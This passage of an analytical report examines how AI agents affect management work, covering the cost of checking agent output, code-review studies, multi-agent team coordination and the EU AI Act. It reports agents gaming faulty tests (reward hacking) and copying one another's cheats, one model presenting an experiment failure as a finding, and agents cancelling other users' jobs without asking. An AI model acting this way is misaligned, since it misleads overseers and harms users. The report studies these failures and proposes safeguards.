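The bureau groups first-line supervisors with the workers they supervise, so its count of managers leaves out the jobs that flattening affects most. A shop that gives its floor supervisor the title of operations manager raises the official share of managers without changing how anyone works. The rising share fits the multiplying case, in which easier communication leads to more coordination, but more generous job titles would explain part of it just as well. Neither the survey nor the company studies measure the hours people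 spend coordinating.

### How far this carries over to agents

The distinction between information and communication technology carries over best to AI agents. Block's planned world model, for example, would work like ERP when an engineer looks up an answer and like an intranet when an executive checks on her team. Most companies will probably buy agents that do both, so whether authority moves up or down will depend largely on whom managers allow to see the agents' information and whom they allow to act on it.

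The sizes of these effects carry over less well to AI agents. A project board shows people what they need to coordinate, but they still have to write the update, chase the late supplier and move the deadline. An agent can do those things itself, so the 3% drop in managerial intensity is a poor guide to how many managers agents could replace. It is more useful as a reason to doubt claims that software will soon make most managers unnecessary, since earlier tools came with similar promises and had modest effects.

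AI agents may also need more checking than earlier systems did. People don't have to read every entry in an ERP system to find out whether the software made it up, but somebody may have to check when an agent writes a supplier's contract or closes a customer's complaint. None of these studies measured a technology whose output needed much checking, so they aren't evidence against the argument that checking will take up the time agents save.

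Earlier software gives some idea of how quickly agents might change management. The products that Gulati and colleagues tracked had existed since the early 2000s, yet only 3.5% of the firms they studied mentioned one in job advertisements in 2010, and 41% in 2019. Managerial intensity was lower in every year they measured after adoption, so most of the delay came before firms adopted the software, not after. Agents may spread faster, because many come as features of software that companies already have. But a company that adjusts by hiring fewer managers, as the adopters did, will still take some years to change its structure.

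Technology can easily get the credit for management cuts that have other causes. In the 1990s, companies bought computers and cut layers of management in the same years, and researchers needed the effects of a trade agreement to show that competition caused some of the cuts. The same problem arises when a company deploys agents and lays off managers in the same quarter, since it may also be facing new rivals, impatient investors or falling sales. To estimate how many of the layoffs agents caused, a researcher would need a comparison group of similar companies under the same pressure that didn't deploy them, much like the 941 firms that never advertised for anyone who knew Jira.

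## What it costs people to check agents' work

The record of earlier software can't show how much time people will spend checking agents. Checking time is a large part of an agent's *verification cost*, the time and money needed to find out whether a piece of work is right. The best evidence comes from software companies, which use agents more than most companies do and keep records of who reviewed what.

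### When delegating pays

Suppose a task takes a person *h* minutes by hand. She could instead spend *d* minutes instructing an agent and *v* minutes checking the result, which has a chance *p* of being usable. If it isn't usable, she does the task herself. On average, delegating takes her *d* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h* minutes, which is less than *h* if

*d* + *v* < *p* × *h*

Suppose a task takes an employee 60 minutes to do by hand, or 5 minutes to explain to an agent and 15 to check, and she does it by hand if the agent fails. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, delegating takes her 38 minutes on average. If it succeeds 30% of the time, delegating takes 62 minutes, so doing the work herself is faster. She breaks even when the agent succeeds one time in three.

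She could also send failed work back to the agent until it is right. If every attempt has the same chance of success, she needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so a finished task takes (*d* + *v*)/*p* minutes of her time. This beats working by hand under exactly the same condition. In an eight-hour day, she could finish this many tasks:

| Chance the work is usable | Minutes per task if she redoes failures | Tasks per day | Minutes per task if she sends failures back | Tasks per day |
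|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62 | 7.7 | 67 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 50 | 9.6 | 40 | 12.0 |
| 70% | 38 | 12.6 | 29 | 16.8 |
| 90% | 26 | 18.5 | 22 | 21.6 |
| 100% | 20 | 24.0 | 20 | 24.0 |

In the time a worker would take to finish eight tasks by hand, she can finish almost 22 by using an agent that is right 90% of the time and sending failures back to it. A perfect agent would add only two or three more, because she would still spend 15 minutes on each check. Halving the checking time would take her from 22 to about 35. Once agents are fairly reliable, faster checking increases output more than further improvements to the agent.

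The number of agents she can run depends on how long they take per task. Suppose an agent takes 40 minutes, roughly what GPT-6 Astra needs on OSWorld 2.0, and waits for her to check its work before starting another task. Each agent then finishes one task an hour and takes up 20 minutes of her time, so she can keep three busy. If agents worked four times as fast, each would finish a task every half hour, and she could keep only one and a half busy. She would check 24 pieces of work a day in both cases. A high number of agents per employee may therefore only mean that the agents are slow.

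The rule assumes that a check finds every error, that the agent's computing costs nothing and that a failed draft is worthless. None of these assumptions is exactly true in practice, and the evidence below helps to judge how far off each one is.

### Twice as much code to review

Programmers usually submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, so the researchers treat the results as an upper bound on what a typical firm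 would see.

The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues compared people's output before and after they started using AI with their coworkers' output in the same months, and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to adopting the tools. The rest of the increase happened among all developers at once, so AI may or may not have caused it.

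More people were writing code, too, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, and the load on each reviewer doubled. Multiplying the shares that He and colleagues report by the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
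| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviews with comments grew by about two thirds, only slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. The company did more careful checking by having more people do it, not because people got faster at it. It also let nine times as many changes through without any human review.

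After the mandate, pull requests that the company labeled as AI-written also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The 20% is elapsed time, which includes waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent 20% more time reading.

The slowest carefully reviewed pull requests still took longer to merge in 2026 than before the surge. Before the surge, one in ten pull requests with a commented human review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across all pull requests shrank again in 2026, but He and colleagues attribute this to more changes skipping careful review.

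Even so, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. These results are decent evidence that the company could stop reviewing many changes without an immediate drop in quality, but weak evidence about slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Half of the company's pull requests were getting silent approvals even before AI. A company that reads less of its code may also miss problems that would otherwise lead it to undo a change.

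The agents' computing was also expensive. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 for each pull request. That equals nearly 12 minutes of work for an engineer who costs $100 an hour, close to the 15-minute check in the example above.

Managers increased their output most after adopting AI, by about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for engineers at different levels. There were only 42 managers, and most had probably written little code before, but He and colleagues think AI lets managers contribute code again. If so, some of the time that agents free up would go to doing work instead of coordinating it.

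Human review has also declined in public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI repositories run by 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no signs of AI, the same share as before agents came into use. For pull requests with signs of AI, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

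### More code, few more releases

Reviewing is one of several steps between writing code and shipping a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared what each did next. The tools were autocomplete that suggests code as people type, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone and hand back a finished pull request.

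Using all of these raised the number of *commits*, the bundles of changes that developers save as they go, by 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. Suppose a stage receives *A* times as much from the stage before while people put in the same effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, it then produces

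(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. The 0.75 is how heavily each stage depends on the one before it. The cube comes from an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. Applying the formula stage by stage gives the middle two columns below.

| Output, as a multiple of its level before AI | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, by the formula | Unlimited free code, by the formula | All tools, measured |
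|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 3.3 | no limit | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.51 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 1.32 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.3 |

By this formula, a tool that only wrote code could raise releases by at most about 9%, however much it wrote, and autocomplete had already reached that limit. Agents did better because they also helped with later steps, such as assembling changes and opening pull requests. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving up the chain as AI improves, and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow.

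The model doesn't show that checking is the bottleneck, because it treats design, testing, review and deciding what to build as one kind of human effort and holds that effort fixed. Some of the missing output may also be in bigger releases, since a project that releases monthly may keep to its schedule and put more into each version.

Some of the extra code went into software that hardly anyone used. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before agents to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps were worse or whether users had no more attention to give. Either way, something similar happens inside a company when reports become easy to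 write.

In MIT Sloan's account of the research, Demirer advises managers to look at where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there. At companies that have already given their programmers agents, that is probably review.

### Work without a test suite

A programmer can often run automatic tests on an agent's code before reading it, but nobody can do that with a research plan. The staff tasks that Epoch AI gave to models are therefore closer to most office work than coding is. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 of them, including drafting short research articles. Hong and colleagues report that even the best models' work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

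Taken literally, this makes *p* zero and delegating a waste of time. But a flawed draft can still help if fixing it is quicker than starting over. In the earlier example, instructing and checking take 20 minutes and doing the job by hand takes 60, so delegating saves time if repairs take less than 40 minutes. Sometimes they take longer. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher had the older Claude Opus 4.5 write an article and found enough wrong with its style and facts that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. In the earlier example, rewriting from scratch would bring the total to 80 minutes, 20 more than doing the job without the agent.

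Some errors are also hard to find. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it capped the length of other models' answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the conclusions would have been misled. To catch the mistake, she would have had to check the experiment's setup, which takes much longer than reading a summary.

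The time it takes to find errors doesn't fall in proportion as models improve. Hong reported that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against Epoch's standard in November and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Someone checking the stronger model's work still has to read all of it to find what is wrong. Checking time falls sharply only when people trust a model enough on some task to stop checking every result. Epoch seems to have reached that point with basic charts. It dropped them from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

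### When someone else does the checking

The break-even rule assumes that the person who delegates also checks. An employee who skips the check saves herself 15 minutes but may leave a colleague with much more work. Researchers call the result "workslop". In a survey of 1,150 full-time U.S. employees reported by Fortune (2025), 40% said they had received some in the past month, and they spent almost two hours dealing with each piece. Just under half of it came from peers, 18% from direct reports and 16% from managers or others higher up.

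Colleagues of the same rank do this checking on top of their own jobs, so it won't appear in any count of managers. The survey estimated the cost at $186 per employee per month, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000, according to a later Fortune article. But $186 a month for all 10,000 people comes to about $22 million a year, so the $9 million makes sense only if the $186 applies to the roughly 40% who had received workslop.

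The survey asked people about the bad pieces of work but gives no count of the good ones, so these numbers don't show that companies lose time overall by using AI. Suppose an employee spends 5 minutes instructing an agent instead of 60 doing the task, sends the result on unchecked, and her colleague loses 115 minutes whenever it is bad. The company still saves time as long as fewer than about 48% of the pieces are bad.

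Zapier, which sells automation software, surveyed more than 1,100 business users of AI. According to ITPro's *Workers are wasting half a day each week fixing AI ‘workslop’*, the average respondent spends over half a workday a week revising, correcting or redoing AI output, and only 2% never need to revise it. Yet 92% say AI makes them more productive. Workers without AI training spent less time on cleanup, but only 69% of them reported a benefit, compared with 94% of trained workers. Short cleanup times may therefore mean that people use AI little or don't check its output closely.

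Checking also takes longer when the checker doesn't know that a machine did the work. The University of Melbourne's *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI and 55% had passed off its output as their own. More than a quarter said AI had increased their workload, pressure and time on mundane tasks. But half said they use AI instead of collaborating with colleagues, which may remove some coordination work but also whatever those colleagues would have noticed.

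### AI reviewers

If people can't check agents' work fast enough, a company can have AI check it too. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. AI therefore took over some of the reviewing instead of only adding another check.

An AI assistant can also make human reviewers faster. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average time to review a pull request by 23%. That saving is small compared with the growth in volume. If each reviewer's load doubles and each review takes 23% less time, reviewers still spend 54% more time on reviews.

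Developers mostly use AI as an assistant when they review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but only 13% to 23% let it generate comments on its own. AI comments also added to the checking, since 89% verified that the comments were valid when an AI had commented on a pull request. Teams that used AI for review reported at least as much trouble with review volume as teams that didn't, perhaps because that trouble led them to adopt it.

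In Epoch's November test, AI models preferred their own output to better human work. An AI reviewer with that bias would pass drafts that a person should send back, and would make it harder to stop errors from spreading between agents.

AI review probably works best as a filter. A quarter of the developers in the survey used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention. If AI can reliably pick out the one change in five that could do real harm, people can spend their 15 minutes there. The filter's value depends on how many dangerous changes it misses, which a company can estimate by having people carefully review a random sample of the changes the AI passed.

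### Whether checking has become cheaper

In Xu and colleagues' model, spans of control narrow before they widen. The model assumes that people check all of the AI's work and that each check takes a fixed time. Companies plainly do not check all of it, but there is little evidence on whether the time per check is fixed.

Better models do not seem to have made checking quicker at the company He and colleagues studied. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 arrived during the study, but the delay for careful review never returned to its earlier level. He and colleagues write that the company kept up by routing changes around human reviewers, "rather than by reviewing each PR any faster". They also found that AI users' output rose no more than non-users' after any new model, though so few people still worked without AI by then that the comparison is weak. Demirer and colleagues, by contrast, found that early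 Claude Code users' commits rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Better models therefore seem to have produced more work to check, at least in some places.

Nobody has timed how long people take to check agents' work across several generations of models, but researchers have shown how to do it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), people labeled screen recordings to separate time spent waiting for the AI, reading its output and cleaning up its code. Developers in that trial were 19% slower with AI than without it. That result is too old to be a good guide to today's agents, but repeating the labeling with each new model would show whether each check is taking less time.

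For now, the safest estimate is that a careful check takes about as long as it used to and that people do fewer checks per piece of work.

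## What it costs agents to coordinate with one another

A company short of human reviewers could put its agents in teams, have a lead agent assign the work, and have people review only what each team delivers. The agents would use computing power to direct and inform one another, which is also coordination overhead, even if nobody is paid a salary to do it. Human teams, the obvious precedent, get less efficient as they grow.

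### Why teams slow down as they grow

Fred Brooks drew on his experience managing IBM's OS/360 project when he observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. According to The Jargon File's *Brooks's Law*, the gain from splitting work among N programmers grows in proportion to N, while the effort of coordinating them and merging their work grows in proportion to N². Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* adds that newcomers must first learn about the project, and that Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification".

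The N² comes from counting links. If all *n* members of a team talk to one another, they have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which makes 45 for a team of 10 and 190 for a team of 20. Suppose each link takes up 2% of the working time of the person at either end. The team then does the work of

*n* × (1 − 0.02(*n* − 1))

full-time people. That is 8.2 people for a team of 10, 13 for a team of 25, and only 8.8 for a team of 40. If a link took 0.2% of each member's time, as it might between agents, the best size would be about 250 instead of about 25. Cheaper links allow a much larger team, but at some size another member still does harm.

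A leader cuts the communication links in a team to one per worker, so a team of 20 that includes its leader has 19. Every message then has to pass through the leader, and an AI leader is limited by its context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, measured in word fragments called tokens. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) puts the largest number of workers at the size of the lead's window divided by the length of each worker's message. With a window of 200,000 tokens, a lead can read 40 reports of 5,000 tokens but only 10 reports of 20,000. Lead agents, like human managers, therefore have a limited span of control, and a bigger team needs either shorter reports or a second layer of leads.

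### What the messages cost

Handing work from one agent to another takes almost no time. Zettl and Gosmar (2026), in *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, gave 135 short programming tasks to a chain of three agents, a planner, a coder and a reviewer, all running on Claude Opus 5.5. Handoffs took 7.2 milliseconds each and made up 0.11% of the running time. But the chain cost 3.22 times as much as a single call to the same model, took 3.24 times as long, and solved no more tasks. Three agents write more text than one, and each later agent has to reread what a single agent would already have in its context window.

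An agent can join a project in the time it takes to read the files, while a new colleague might need weeks, but the company pays for that reading once per agent. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* reports that teams of agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, because of duplicated context, messages and summaries for handoffs. At the customer-support company in the previous section, computing cost about $19 per pull request. If using teams multiplied that by 3 to 10, each pull request would cost $57 to $190, equal to 34 minutes to almost two hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

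Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, looked for the best team size by having 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, but total token use rose with each larger team they tried. Part of the drop in tokens per agent up to that size may come from dividing a fixed amount of planning among more agents. The study used an older model, Kimi K2.

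### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and instructions throughout. In the four kinds of team, the agents either never talked, debated as equals, reported to a lead, or reported to a lead and also talked among themselves. These are the changes in success rate relative to one agent:

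| Task | One agent's success rate | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while another read the news, but in Minecraft each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and crafted the object in three turns, whereas a team assigned the recipe and the inventory to two extra agents, even though there was nothing useful for them to find out.

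Kim and colleagues gave every system about the same number of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt. A single agent used 7.2 turns, a team under a lead agent used 27.7, and a team with both a lead and side conversations used 44.3, so the teams had far fewer tokens per turn. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the token totals were only loosely matched, because Kim and colleagues describe no cap that stopped a run at the limit.

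They also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents didn't communicate and 4.4-fold in teams with a lead agent. These figures are estimates from the logs of how much extra work coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, so the teams didn't produce 17 times as many wrong answers.

Once a single agent got more than about 45% of tasks right, adding agents tended to lower the score. *PACE* (2026) cites the same threshold from the version of the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The threshold is approximate because it comes from six benchmarks, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, it suggests that as models improve, fewer tasks will be worth giving to a team of agents, at least for the same computing budget.

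Newer experiments let teams spend more. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 models rebuild 200 programs whose code they couldn't see. Teams with a lead beat a single agent but cost 3 to 7 times as much and mostly took longer. The extra money was best spent on exploring the program and planning before anyone wrote code. A lead that used its workers only for that and wrote the code itself scored as well as one that delegated everything, at half the cost. Adding coders beyond four stopped helping because they split the program into more files for the lead to combine. Letting agents message each other during the work didn't improve results either. Most messages were status reports to a lead that would receive each worker's results anyway.

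*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to use 100 agents for 12 hours each. On 12 long tasks, including mathematical proofs and code for graphics chips, ten separate teams of ten beat the best of 100 lone agents on ten of them and scored 27% higher on average. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one. Members of a small team shared a forum and copied what worked, but in a large team the same copying pulled everyone toward one solution.

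When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an agent that assigned the work, the teams did worse than agents working alone on all three tasks they report, because workers had to wait for the manager. This can be consistent with Samway and colleagues' result, because they compared a led team with one agent on a much smaller budget, while Wang and colleagues compared theirs with an equal number of independent agents. A led team can do better than that single agent and still do worse than ten agents working independently.

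Picking the best of ten teams' results without reviewing each one requires an automatic score, which all 12 tasks had. If the teams were writing marketing plans, someone would have to read all ten.

### Lost information and conflicting goals

Cemri and colleagues (2025) produced the best-known classification of why agent teams fail. They sorted more than 1,600 logs from seven software frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, according to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that about 42% of the failures were design faults, such as unclear roles or no rule for when to stop. About 37% arose between agents, for example when one acted on an assumption another didn't share. The rest were failures to check the result. Cemri and colleagues expected that better models alone would not fix these problems, and some 2026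 experiments support this view.

Agents, like layers of managers, lose information when they summarize. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that a single agent matched or beat teams of agents on questions that take several linked steps, when both were given the same amount of thinking.

Agents also lose information when nobody planned them as a team. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when two developers each send an agent into the same code with a separate request. When the requests called for conflicting changes to the same lines, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent that knew both requests satisfied them 62% of the time, while two agents working in parallel did so 16% of the time. When the changes only had to fit together, the figures were 86%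 and 57%. Letting the agents message each other recovered little of the loss. They wrote about the right things but read messages late or never, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Having them take turns raised the success rate to around half, but lost the speed of working in parallel.

Requests can also compete for scarce resources. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen had 4 to 16 researchers each send an agent to run jobs on a shared budget that was too small for all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. In bigger teams, many agents did nothing. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also canceled or shrank other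 users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, which Opus 5 never did.

Ordinary management practices improved the teams' results. Teams serving four or eight users outperformed the single agent once they had a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value. In a second setting, four agents competed to get their code into a release before a deadline. They reached 97% of the best possible value once they had a lead, knew the release manager's priorities, and saw the lead drop the last item from the list. One agent handling all the requests reached 92% or 93%.

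Agents can evidently apply a rule for settling conflicts, but in both settings the experimenters supplied the rule. A company would need someone with the authority to decide which department's jobs matter more, and Block's plan leaves that dispute unresolved.

### How one agent's cheating spreads

Agents that can see each other's work can copy each other's faults. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it passed the test, for instance by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

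Most experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of its family. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, which labeled anything that had passed the tests "accepted". Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labeled "rejected", cheated too. Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came before the record showed the cheat as accepted. In one experiment with an unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

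Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid placed one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbors. Three rounds after the cheat first appeared, 30% of the agents were cheating when honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

Testing agents one at a time would therefore give a badly misleading picture of a team. If each of ten agents has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, the chance that at least one does is 52%. If the system accepts that cheat and every agent sees it, about half of all second-round work will be bad, averaged across all teams, including those where nobody cheated. With twenty agents, that share is nearly three quarters.

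The tasks in these experiments had no honest way to pass, which should be rare in a well-run company, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The effect also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites other work in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The habit hardly carried over to fresh agents that had only their predecessor's notes. Of these, 39% cheated on a new problem if the predecessor had seen a cheat, compared with 32% if it had not.

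### What a team still needs from people

Agents avoid much of what slows down human teams. They hand off work in milliseconds, learn a project's background by reading, and need no meetings. The computing this takes should get cheaper, but that won't fix conflicts over whose request comes first, details lost in summaries, or mistakes that agents copy from one another. People can prevent some of these failures by setting priorities, defining what counts as finished, and choosing what agents see of each other's work. That effort grows mainly with the number of teams, so larger teams need less of it per agent.

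Errors that spread between agents also change how people should check the work. Suppose 50 teams of 20 agents produce 1,000 pieces of work, and all the work from three teams is bad. A person who checks one piece from each team, at 15 minutes each, spends 12.5 hours and finds all three teams, which accounts for all 60 bad pieces. If the 60 were scattered at random, the same 50 checks would find three of them on average. Spot checks are more useful when agents on a team copy each other, provided that people sample every team and don't rely on the test the agents exploited.

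Checking early matters even more. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents be able to reverse an acceptance. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so even a prompt correction leaves most of the damage in place. It would be better for a person to examine the acceptance test before the team starts, and the first accepted piece of code before teammates can see it.

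## How far law and liability require human overseers

A company can drop a human check that costs more than it saves, unless a law requires the check or a court would punish the company for leaving it out. The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law on the subject, only partly supports the view that the law will keep oversight and compliance jobs safe however good agents become. It requires human overseers for some uses of AI but rarely specifies how much work they must do, and most of its duties for companies that use AI have not taken effect yet.

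### What the AI Act requires of companies that use AI

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The rest are systems intended for uses listed in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), including hiring, promoting, dismissing, monitoring and evaluating workers, scoring people's credit, and pricing life and health insurance.

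The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a "deployer", a company that uses a high-risk system. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. For the listed uses, companies must also tell people when the system makes, or helps make, decisions about them.

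The article does not set a number of overseers, a minimum time per case or a share of cases they must read. It leaves companies free to organize their own staff. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it in any particular case and stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Under the AI Act alone, a loan officer would have to be able to reject any decision the system makes, but the bank would not have to review every loan file.

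EU data protection law also gives people the right to ask for human involvement in many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, such as a refusal of credit. The amount of work this creates depends on how many people ask.

In one case the Act sets a minimum number of people per decision. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by face, at least two trained people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

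The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, and postponed the duties for safety components in products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said compliance had become a heavier burden than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time.

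The regulation also exempts systems already in use when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that puts a credit-scoring system into service in the autumn of 2027 and does not significantly change its design would be exempt. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their systems stay the same. The exemption will probably matter less for agents than for older software, because companies often replace the model inside an agent within months, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

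Every company that uses AI at work already has a duty to help its staff understand the technology. Lawmakers also weakened this duty in July. Companies used to have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Now they have to take measures to support it, and a training course would probably be enough, because they don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level.

### Which office agents count as high-risk

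Most of the clerical coordination that agents do falls outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Employment* treats systems that book desks or track parcels as out of scope. It exempts systems that schedule job interviews, or turn the hours employees have entered into monthly attendance reports, because they do a narrow or preparatory task. But software that assigns client work to a law firm's junior lawyers based on their billing hours and how quickly they answer email is high-risk. So is a scheduler that gives the best shifts to workers with the best punctuality and ratings.

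Managers do work on both sides of this line. If an engineer in Europe used Block's world model to check whether the lending team would finish on time, that use would probably fall outside the rules. If Block used it to score the engineers on that team for promotion, it would be high-risk. The Act therefore offers little protection to managers who pass on information and more to those who judge people, whose work agents were less likely to take over anyway.

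A high-risk AI system stays high-risk even when a person is involved in its work. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's summary of guidelines that the Commission published for comment in May 2026, explains that human involvement changes neither the purpose of a system nor the area it works in. Splitting the job among several agents doesn't change the classification either, because the draft treats linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system.

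Companies that build their own agents may face heavier duties than companies that buy them. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its developer markets it for broad use without clearly and consistently excluding high-risk uses. If the developer excludes those uses and a customer changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one, the customer takes on the developer's obligations, which include technical documentation and a quality management system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), published by a law firm, gives the example of creating an agent to sift résumés or manage performance. If the original developer has clearly ruled out such a change, it doesn't have to give the customer its documentation.

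This gives employers a reason to buy a finished hiring system from a specialist, which can spread the cost of compliance over many clients. It slightly favors moving work from firms to markets. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### Commitments by American developers

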